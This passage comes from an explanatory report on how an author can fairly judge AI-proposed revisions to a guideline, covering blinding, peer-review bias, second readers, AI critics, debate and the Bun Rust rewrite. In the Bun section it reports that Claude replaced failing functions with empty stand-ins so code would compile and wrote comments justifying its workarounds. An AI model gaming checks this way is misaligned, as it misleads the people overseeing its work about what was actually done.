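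The bias can be estimated from this result using the earlier model of a judge's score, *q* − *b* + *e*. The true improvement, *q*, is zero in these pairs, so the specialist accepts a revision only when the noise, *e*, is greater than the bias, *b*. The specialist accepted 8 of 40 revisions, or 20%. If the noise follows a bell curve, *b* is about 0.84 times the noise's standard deviation. A revision has to be better than the original by that much for the specialist to be as likely to accept it as to reject it.

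The specialist may prefer the originals because of something the outside doctors missed, rather than out of pride. A colleague can check this by judging the same 40 pairs blind. If the colleague also picks the original about 32 times, the two versions were probably not equally good, whereas a count of about 20 makes it more likely that the preference is the specialist's own.

### Has the blinding failed?

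Asking judges to guess the source helps show whether they recognised it, but people's guesses also depend on what they like. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when people love a work of art made by an AI, they tend to think a human made it. In one of its datasets, 230 people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, and guessed the source of each poem only after rating it. That order at least keeps the guess from influencing the rating.

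If the specialist assumes that the version they prefer is their own, they will guess correctly in 32 of the 40 pairs without recognising any of the text. The other eight pairs, in which they preferred the revision, are more informative, because a specialist who guesses from preference will get all eight wrong, while one who recognises the text will get most of them right. The same check would be useful for the software maintainers, who may have recognised patches that their projects had already merged.

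Blinding works fairly well on strangers. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three computing conferences to name an author of each paper if they thought they knew one. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were not clearly more accurate. Reviewers who guessed were right 72% to 85% of the time. A colleague in a small field who has read the specialist's work for years may therefore well recognize it despite the blinding.

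### How names affect peer reviewers

Two experiments show how much an author's name can change a stranger's judgment. The 2017 conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM) randomly split its reviewers into two groups. One group saw the authors' names and institutions (*single-blind* review), and the other did not (*double-blind* review). Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviewers from each group, as planned.

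*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) used the double-blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether names affected the single-blind reviewers' verdicts on papers of similar quality. The odds of a favourable verdict were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those from a top university and 2.10 times as high for those from a top company. If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance, a famous author raises it to about 35% and a top company to about 41%.

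Reviewers had also told the conference which papers they wanted to review, and the single-blind group could see who the authors were while choosing. Some of the difference could therefore come from who reviewed which paper.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by sending a single finance paper to many reviewers. The paper was by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A journal editor sent about 3,300 invitations, and 534 reviewers returned reports. The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author and whose copy of the paper named one author or neither.

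| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

A laureate's record may be a fair reason to expect a good paper, but reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the same data supported the same conclusions better. The effect may be smaller for other papers, since few pairs of authors differ as much in fame as these two.

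When the invitation itself named Inoua, the reviewers who agreed to take part were milder, and Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Names can therefore affect who agrees to review as well as what they decide. If colleagues can choose which revisions to review, the tester should hide the names before they choose.

A junior colleague who knows that an eminent specialist wrote the original might defer to it, just as reviewers deferred to Smith. But these experiments can't show what happens when the specialist judges revisions to their own work.

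### Does an "AI" label change the verdict?

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers assessed the same Python code. Those who read that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found no such penalty among 447 engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, each randomly labeled as written by a junior or senior engineer, with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. But engineers rated the same code lower when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work.

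Butler and colleagues think familiarity with AI explains the difference. Nearly 98% of their engineers used AI to write code, and in the earlier experiment the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the label, which was part of a short message about the code. Both experiments concern a person who used AI as a tool, so people might react differently to a revision that comes straight from an AI.

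Results for ordinary readers are mixed too. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people in 2023 and 2024, in which disclosing AI use lowered ratings of creative writing by an average of 6.2%. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that whether 254 readers saw a human author's name or an AI's had no reliable effect on their ratings of two very short stories. Readers who saw a human's name thought the story had taken about 148 minutes to write, compared with 6 minutes for those who saw an AI's. The study was too small to rule out a modest penalty for stories labeled as AI-written.

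In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred relationship advice written by an AI whether the label credited a human or an AI. But about 31% failed a recall check, so the label may have been too easy to overlook.

A label can also make people worse at telling good material from bad. The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated health posts. An AI label made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible. If the same happened with revisions to a guideline, the label would lead the author to reject more good revisions and accept more bad ones.

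Haverals and Martin (2025) suggest in *The human-authorship halo* that using a language model as the fresh judge could make things worse. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, with GPT-4's versions, and to pick the one that better matched a given style. Some saw correct authorship labels, some saw swapped labels, and some saw none.

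| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently, but removing the labels takes almost no effort.

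Hiding the label doesn't make a judge neutral. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version slightly more than half the time, and the editors who didn't know the source of their abstracts made fewer changes to the AI's abstracts. If judges are biased toward fluent prose, hiding the label won't change that, and it may remove the suspicion of AI that limited that bias.

### What a blinded judge loses

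Sometimes the source is useful evidence. Suppose 30% of the AI's past dose changes were wrong, compared with 5% of a human editor's. A judge who accepts 90% of correct changes and 40% of wrong ones reads a new change from each. If the judge accepts both, the chance that the AI's is wrong is

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 16%

The same calculation for the human editor gives about 2%. A judge who knew the source would have good reason to check the AI's dose again.

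The judge may also need the reason for a change. If the AI proposes a one-week interval because of a recent trial, a colleague who sees only "one week" and "two weeks" can't weigh the trial against the lab delay at the rural clinics. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed code with labels saying that an AI had written some of it. The labels also showed the instruction supposedly given to the AI, and 14 of the practitioners used it to work out what the code was meant to do. The practitioners spent longer on the labelled code but read it no more thoroughly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves it to future research to find out which background information improves reviews of AI-written code.

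Conferences have dealt with this by revealing names late or only when necessary. According to Le Goues and colleagues, one conference gave reviewers the names as soon as they submitted a first review, and in a couple of cases knowing the names helped them understand the paper. The chair of another conference revealed names only if a reviewer couldn't assess the paper without them, and very few requests met that standard.

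### Who should judge blind, and when

The colleague should start with all three facts hidden and, as with recusal, judge once before reading the reasons and once after. They should learn who wrote each version only after the second judgment. The reasons have to come second here because a note about the nine-day lab delay reveals which version is the specialist's.

Revealing the source late seems fairly safe. At WSDM, reviewers who had judged blind learned the authors' names before discussing the papers. They then changed 41 of their roughly 1,000 scores, while reviewers who had known the names from the start changed 32. That difference could easily be chance. The number may be low partly because people are reluctant to change a verdict they have already recorded, in which case useful context revealed late could also have little effect.

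Hiding which version is the original is worth trying with the specialist only for old or heavily revised passages. The tester can still hide the colleague's verdict and whether each revision came from a person or the AI. Mixing in human revisions takes extra work and, judging by the Microsoft result, may achieve little if the specialist uses AI every day. That time is probably better spent on the equal-quality pairs, which can reveal a preference for the original even when the specialist recognises every word.

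The AI's error record is more useful to whoever decides which revisions need extra checks. If the AI's dose changes are often wrong, that person can require every new dose, including those from human editors, to be checked against the drug's official label. The judge can then stay blind, because the correct dose doesn't depend on who proposed it.

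## Does a second reader who argues against the change help?

Hiding names can make a judge fairer, but it doesn't help them notice problems. In the 200-revision example, Judge A accepted 20 of the 50 harmful revisions. An *adversarial second reader*, a person or model whose task is to find reasons against a revision or the judge's verdict, might catch some of them. Unlike rotation, adding this reader keeps the specialist and their knowledge in the process.

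There are three ways to use a second reader, and each needs a rule for disagreements.

| Design | What happens | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Second verdict | A colleague judges the revisions without seeing the specialist's verdicts | A fixed rule (for example, one objection blocks a change) or a third person |
| Critic | A colleague sees what the specialist accepted and looks for reasons against it | The specialist, unless the critic has a veto |
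| Debate | One person or model argues for the revision and another argues against it | A judge who hears both sides, either the specialist or somebody else |

The colleague who gives a second verdict isn't asked to argue, but if the two verdicts differ, the difference serves as an objection. In a debate, the specialist could argue for the original while someone else decides, which would recuse the specialist from judging.

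### How many of the 20 would a second reader catch?

Suppose a second reader also misses 40% of harmful revisions, independently of Judge A. That reader misses 40% of the 20, which leaves 8 in the guideline.

Suppose instead that the reader trained under the specialist and shares the same blind spots. They miss 14 of the 20, or 70%. This reader can still score as well as the independent one in a test. If they miss only 6 of the 30 harmful revisions that Judge A rejected, they miss 20 of all 50, which is also 40%. To tell the readers apart, a tester has to give the judge and the reader the same seeded changes and count how many they both miss. Averaging several judges' scores can't remove shared errors either.

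Second readers also object to good revisions. If they object to 20% of the 135 good revisions that Judge A accepted, they raise 27 mistaken objections. The independent reader would then raise 39 objections in total, 12 of them right, compared with 33 objections, 6 of them right, from the reader with the author's blind spots.

The value of these objections depends on who decides. As before, suppose a good revision adds one unit of value and a harmful one subtracts *k*. The table uses the independent reader and invented figures for how well people respond to objections.

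| Who decides | Harmful revisions removed | Good revisions lost | Worth it if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader, by veto | 12 | 27 | 2.25 |
| A third person who is right about 80% of the objections | 9.6 | 5.4 | 0.56 |
| The author, who gives way to half of the right objections and a tenth of the wrong ones | 6 | 2.7 | 0.45 |

If *k* is 5, the third person adds the most value (42.6 units), followed by the veto (33) and the author (27.3). With the reader who shares the author's blind spots, half as many harmful revisions are removed, so every figure in the last column doubles. Neither reader helps if the author never gives way.

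The independent reader should also look at the 45 revisions that Judge A rejected. At the same error rates, the reader would support 12 of the 15 good ones, but also 12 of the 30 harmful ones.

### Two readers for every mammogram

The best evidence on second opinions comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and say whether to recall the woman for more tests. Those tests, and any cancers that appear later, help show who was right.

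Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screenings. The readers didn't see each other's verdicts, and one vote was enough to recall a woman. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer, which raised the number of cancers found by 13% and added 530 false alarms.

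The extra cancers tended to be lower grade, and some might never have caused harm. Coolen and colleagues also point out that the first readers might have read differently without a second reader to catch what they missed. An author who knows someone will check their verdicts could likewise become less careful.

The choice of second reader matters too. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared eight radiologists, and the two who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

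Seeing the first reader's verdict can influence the second reader's. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see that verdict and 69.8% when they couldn't. If the first reader had found nothing wrong, the second reader wanted a recall about 2.3% of the time either way. Whether readers saw the verdict depended mostly on the screening centre, so other differences between centres may have contributed.

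An accepted revision is somewhat like an all-clear, so this result is mildly reassuring about showing a critic what the specialist accepted. But the second radiologist was disagreeing with a colleague's reading of an image, while the critic would be disagreeing with an author's judgment of their own guideline.

### An AI as one of the readers

English breast screening centres send disagreements between readers to a third reader or a group. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes earlier research showing that this arbitration reduces recalls with little loss of detection. Arbitration becomes more important when one of the readers is an AI.

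Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past records from two London centres to test what would have happened if Google's AI had replaced the second reader. Pairs of human readers settled the cases that needed arbitration. The final results were about as good as with two human readers, and the number of first and second readings by people fell by nearly half. But arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283.

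The human arbiters also overruled the AI in 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had missed 80 of these cancers, which were found only later. But the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a recorded location. Giving the AI a veto would have caught more cancers early, but it would also have recalled roughly 3,900 women without cancer whom arbitration would have spared.

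In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to two human readers in Germany. This raised the number of cancers found among 15,356 women from 105 to 115, but it also raised the number of cases that a panel had to discuss from 1,403 to 2,264. The AI missed 13 cancers that the people caught, so its errors were at least partly different from theirs. Cancers that all three readers missed don't appear in these figures, which is a problem for any attempt to measure shared errors without an answer key.

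The strongest trial, MASAI in Sweden, randomised about 106,000 women, but it did not test the AI as a separate second reader. The AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that this arrangement caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The Swedish figures below come from an interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*

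| Country | Change | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | One human reader to two | 6.2 to 7.0 | 3.0% to 3.6% |
| England | Two human readers to one human and an AI, with arbitration | 7.6 to 7.8 | 4.2% to 3.9% |
| Germany | Two human readers to two humans and an AI | 6.8 to 7.5 | 4.5% to 5.5% |
| Sweden | Two human readers to AI sorting and support | 5.1 to 6.1 | 2.0% to 2.2% |

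The programmes screen different women and use different rules, so the rows are not comparable. The false-alarm rates also don't apply to a guideline. Fewer than one in 100 of the women screened has cancer, while a quarter of the revisions in the invented example were harmful, so objections to revisions should be right more often than screening alarms.

### Does the critic have to mean it?

Radiologists say what they believe, but a critic can also be a *devil's advocate*, whose job is to argue against a proposal whatever they think of it. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled laboratory experiments on this and concluded that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

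Later experiments compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which each participant discussed a compensation case with others whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them favoured a low payment, as the participant did. In some groups, a third argued for a high payment, either as their own opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to. Their arguments were the same in both cases, but the devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more support for what they already believed.

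Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted and rated the solutions that groups produced. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with a devil's advocate, whether or not they knew what the devil's advocate really thought. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist), Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking and that it is hard to argue with someone who is pretending.

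Another option is to have two sides argue. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups make plans using either a devil's advocate or *dialectical inquiry*, which sets opposing plans against each other. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer.

These studies mostly measured thoughts, solutions and plans, not whether people caught a mistake. Sincerity probably matters less when anyone can check the objection, such as when a dose contradicts the drug's label. It may matter more for the structure of the introduction, where a colleague who really dislikes the new version is likely to be more useful than one the specialist has told to dislike it.

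When an AI is told to object to a change, the specialist has less reason to take its objections seriously, as with any devil's advocate, because it would have objected anyway. A simple remedy is to let the AI agree with the change if it thinks the change is good.

### One good critique

By 2024, experiments with AI critics had given mixed results, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the models also invented problems. Debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but it helped less or not at all when the judge could see everything.

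Elasky and colleagues tested a critic that was free to agree. One model solved a hard programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers tried five combinations of models and compared each with a version that had no critic.

In three combinations, the critic reduced the judge's false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its false rejections roughly unchanged. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of bad answers rather than made-up objections.

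In the other two combinations, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and it seemed to make the judge check less. In a sample of one judge's correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a critic is worth having if it has knowledge the judge lacks and the judge checks its claims. For example, a specialist who is told that a dose is too high should check the drug label before agreeing.

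### Debates judged by people

If an AI explains its revisions and nobody argues back, the specialist is in what researchers call *consultancy*, where one adviser argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers. This made the judges less accurate when the advisers had to argue for wrong answers half the time.

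Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge. In their study, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific developments. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

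The gains are real but modest. Guessing at random would have scored 50% in Carro and colleagues' experiment, and the debate group started below that, so some of its improvement may have been a return to that level. The participants were also not experts in what they were judging, and an author who already knows the arguments might gain less from a debate or resist it more.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Human groups were about as accurate after discussing the debate (62.2%) as before (63.0%). If several colleagues judge a disputed revision, meeting to discuss it may therefore help little, and they should at least vote before they meet.

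### The cost of false objections

Objections take time to check, even when they are wrong. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this in an AI that reviews code. They wanted each comment to be worth reading, and measured its expected value as

(chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

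Suppose a correct objection to the guideline saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any objection takes 10 minutes, and a wrong objection wastes another 5. The independent reader is right in 12 of 39 objections, so checking each objection saves about 5 minutes on average, while the reader who shares the author's blind spots is right in 6 of 33, which loses about 3 minutes per objection. For errors that harm patients, the saving would be far larger and both readers would be worth having.

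OpenAI chose to let its AI code reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. By late 2025, OpenAI's programmers changed their code after about 53% of the AI's comments. Some of the other comments may have been correct too, since a programmer can ignore a correct comment.

False objections have been a bigger problem in reviews of scientific papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a 2025 test of AI models on 83 published papers with 91 errors that their authors had confirmed. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's objections matched a confirmed error. Most of the other objections were probably false alarms, though some may have been valid.

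Newer models do better. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human did and tended to exaggerate minor issues. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made.

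*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that the hard part is now deciding which criticisms are justified. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) points out that a long list of criticisms can also influence which issues the judge looks at.

### When the critic shares the reviser's errors

An AI critic from the same model family as the AI that wrote the revisions may share its errors, because models in one family usually learn from similar data and similar training methods. For example, if both have learned an outdated drug dose, one may propose it and the other approve it.

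OpenAI's code reviewer offers some evidence because it uses the same underlying model that writes code. Trębacz and colleagues found that it caught a larger share of known bugs in code written by people than in code written by the AI. Programmers acted on 53% of its comments on human code and 46% of its comments on AI code. Both results could come from blind spots shared by the AI writer and reviewer, or from AI-written bugs being harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues think the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both kinds of code.

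Copies of one model can also talk each other out of the right answer. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a question. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models from different companies, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

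Choosing a critic from another company should therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The three AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, yet pairs of them raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of that overlap may come from giving all three the same instructions. The official label is a more independent check on a dose than any second model.

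### Why one benchmark kept its human judges

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges on its Remote Labor Index with an AI agent. The agent opened the AI's work and the professional's in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The developers adjusted its strictness so that it accepted about as much of the work from four earlier models as the human judges did (3.3%).

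They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress. But it accepted more than twice as much of the new models' work as people did, and the Center kept its human judges.

The Center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it, such as operating design software, and AI agents are weak at those skills. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to make a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but an image generator had made it, and the 3D model was crude. A judge would have to open the 3D file to find this out.

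The Center did find a use for an AI critic. While one agent worked on a project, a separate agent checked the result against the client's instructions and sent it back for changes, which improved the final work. The critic didn't have to be a reliable final judge to help, because people still decided whether the work was good enough.

This suggests that the guideline should call for using an AI to raise objections before relying on it for verdicts. If the AI does give verdicts, someone should compare a sample of them with human verdicts each time a new model starts proposing revisions, because a standard that was strict enough for the old model may be too lenient for the new one.

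### Can a less expert reader challenge the author?

An author might object that nobody available knows the subject as well as they do. A junior doctor can't sensibly overrule a kidney specialist on when to repeat a urine test, and a veto would let the less informed person decide.

But a second reader can help without a veto by asking for a reason, a source or a test. The junior doctor can ask "Why two weeks?", "Which trial supports 'offer'?" or "Does the new dose match the label?" The specialist can answer the first question by mentioning the lab delay. If the second has no answer, the junior doctor has found a problem without knowing more about kidneys than the specialist.

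The Dutch breast screening programme has readers of this kind. The mammographers who take the X-rays note whether they would recall the woman, but they have no official vote. When a mammographer wanted a recall and both radiologists didn't, a supervising radiologist reviewed the X-rays. Coolen and colleagues report that these reviews led to 22 more recalls, and that six of those women had cancer.

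Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose something similar for peer review. People who need not be experts would read an AI's review of a paper, score the paper and explain where they agree or disagree with the AI. The conference chairs would make the decision. In another part of the process, an AI would examine people's reviews, so neither side would score its own.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways such checks can fail. The check may miss a false claim even when done correctly, or the person may do it incorrectly. Suppose that correctly comparing a dose with the label exposes 80% of wrong doses, and the junior doctor does the comparison correctly 90% of the time. If an incorrect comparison catches nothing, the check catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of wrong doses. That is better than Judge A's 60%, and it takes much less expertise.

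If the second reader has no veto, the specialist could ignore its questions. The editing tool could prevent this by holding back any challenged change to a dose or recommendation until the specialist has written an answer with a source. The specialist would still decide, and "I prefer it this way" could remain an acceptable answer for a stylistic change, such as one to the opening sentence of the introduction.

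## What can be done when there is only one expert?

Sometimes nobody else is available to question the expert or judge the revisions. One person may be the only expert on a rare disease or an old codebase. More often, other experts exist, but there is no money to pay them to read 200 revisions.

Several safeguards still work. No study seems to have compared them for an author working alone, so the order below is based on effort and timing. Two come first because the author can't write criteria with an open mind after seeing the revisions, or log decisions they have forgotten.

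| Safeguard | Cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the criteria and some test cases | A few hours, once | A requirement the author never thought of |
| 2. Start a log | Almost nothing | Everything, until somebody reads the log |
| 3. Have the AI give a reason and a source for each change | Almost nothing | A bad source, or a change missing from the list |
| 4. Wait, then judge in small batches | Delay | A false belief that the author still holds |
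| 5. Run tests and calculations | Some setting up | Anything without a test |
| 6. Ask non-experts narrow questions | Minutes per question | A bad study that the text cites accurately |
| 7. Pay an outsider to check the riskiest changes | The most per change | Whatever the budget doesn't cover |

A software project in 2026 used most of these on a very large scale.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust is a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

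*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Anthropic's Claude translate about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the usage would have cost a customer about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his interest in the result went beyond pride in his code.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, had Claude write the rules down, and read them over. Then he tried them on three files before moving on to all 1,448.

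The trial couldn't reveal every problem. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began interfering with each other's files. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

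### What the tests and the human covered

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms. Nobody had deleted or skipped a test, and he confirmed that they were really running, a sensible precaution because the AI had already used empty functions to get code to compile.

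The port added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them all would take one person about a year. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the Zig original, but he spent much of his time watching the process, reading the output as it came in and checking that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the versions. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Liu (2026) objects that no human had read the whole codebase, and that passing tests doesn't show how a program handles errors, extreme conditions or several tasks at once.

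By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that the port had broken, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one instruction sat inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the version that users get, so the feature worked for developers but failed for some users. Another fault came from a placeholder number that nobody had replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

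The first stable Rust version, 1.4.0, came out in August. The next release notes, Jarred's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list fixes for at least 15 more bugs that weren't there before 1.4.0, including web requests that timed out too early. Jarred doesn't say whether the port or the many new features caused them.

### Was the test suite good enough?

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why anyone should rely on the tests to check a million unreviewed lines when the old code passed the same tests and was still full of bugs. He is right that the tests couldn't show the new code was correct. But Sumner mainly needed to know whether the new version behaved like the old one, and the tests were much better suited to that. Sumner also reports that version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version. Comparing that number with the 19 known regressions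 could make the port look better than it is, because users may not yet have found everything it broke.

Other checks were independent of Sumner's opinion and Bun's own tests. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), someone reported on Bun's public code page days after the merge that the new code could refer to memory that was no longer valid. A checking tool called Miri had exposed the problem, and Bun now runs Miri automatically on part of its code. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, tried the new version on the failures it had seen with the old one, and the new version handled them. For version 1.4, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues added 1,517 tests from the suite of Node.js, an older program that Bun aims to replace (*Bun 1.4*, 2026).

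Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like this needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. The kidney specialist has the knowledge and might find the money, but has no such test suite.

### Why a guideline is harder to test

A port is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so the old version gives the right answer for most tests. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on sceptics who find the rewrite less impressive because Claude had this "oracle" to compare against. A revision to a guideline or policy is often meant to change its instructions, so the old text can't show whether the new text is right. Fully testing a guideline also means following patients for several years, while a computer can run a program thousands of times in an afternoon.

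Software can still test parts of a guideline. It can compare each dose with the official label, redo the arithmetic that adjusts a dose for a patient's weight, and check that the summary table gives the same intervals as the text.

As a substitute for Bun's tests, the specialist could invent 30 patients before the AI starts and write down what the guideline should recommend for each. A medical student or an AI that hasn't seen the answers then applies the revised text to every patient. If a rewritten paragraph has lost its exception for pregnant patients, the recommendation for the pregnant patient on the list will be wrong. A company could test a revised expenses policy the same way, using 30 invented claims.

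Kelley's objection applies here too. The test covers only the cases the specialist thought of, and if the specialist is wrong about a treatment, the answer key will be wrong as well.

### Finding gaps in the criteria

Written criteria have a similar weakness, because people discover some of their criteria only by looking at outputs. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for the missing ones. Several AI models attempt the same task, and another AI compares the attempts. If two attempts differ in a way that matters but get the same marks, the rubric is missing a criterion.

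In an invented example, a user asks an AI to add a column of totals to a sales spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the numbers. Both satisfy every criterion, but only the formulas will update when somebody corrects a sale. The AI would add a criterion about updating and grade the attempts again.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tried the method on 259 spreadsheet tasks. Attempts from three model families led to changes in 29 rubrics, 20 of which had seemed fine when the method used a single attempt. AI reviewers examined 19 of those 20 changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. On 11 of the 19 tasks, the reference solution was wrong.

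An AI wrote most of the rubrics and AI agents did the reviewing, so this is only early evidence of how well the method would work on an expert's criteria. The method can also fail when every model makes the same mistake, because work containing that mistake may then meet the new criteria.

The specialist could test the written criteria on one old chapter. Suppose three models revise the chapter, two of them drop an exception for pregnant patients, and the criteria don't mention exceptions. The specialist adds a criterion, then finalizes the list before seeing revisions to any other chapter. If another gap turns up later, the specialist can add a dated criterion and recheck the earlier verdicts it affects. When all three models disagree with the original text, the specialist should check the original against its sources again, since it may be wrong.

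### Judging alone

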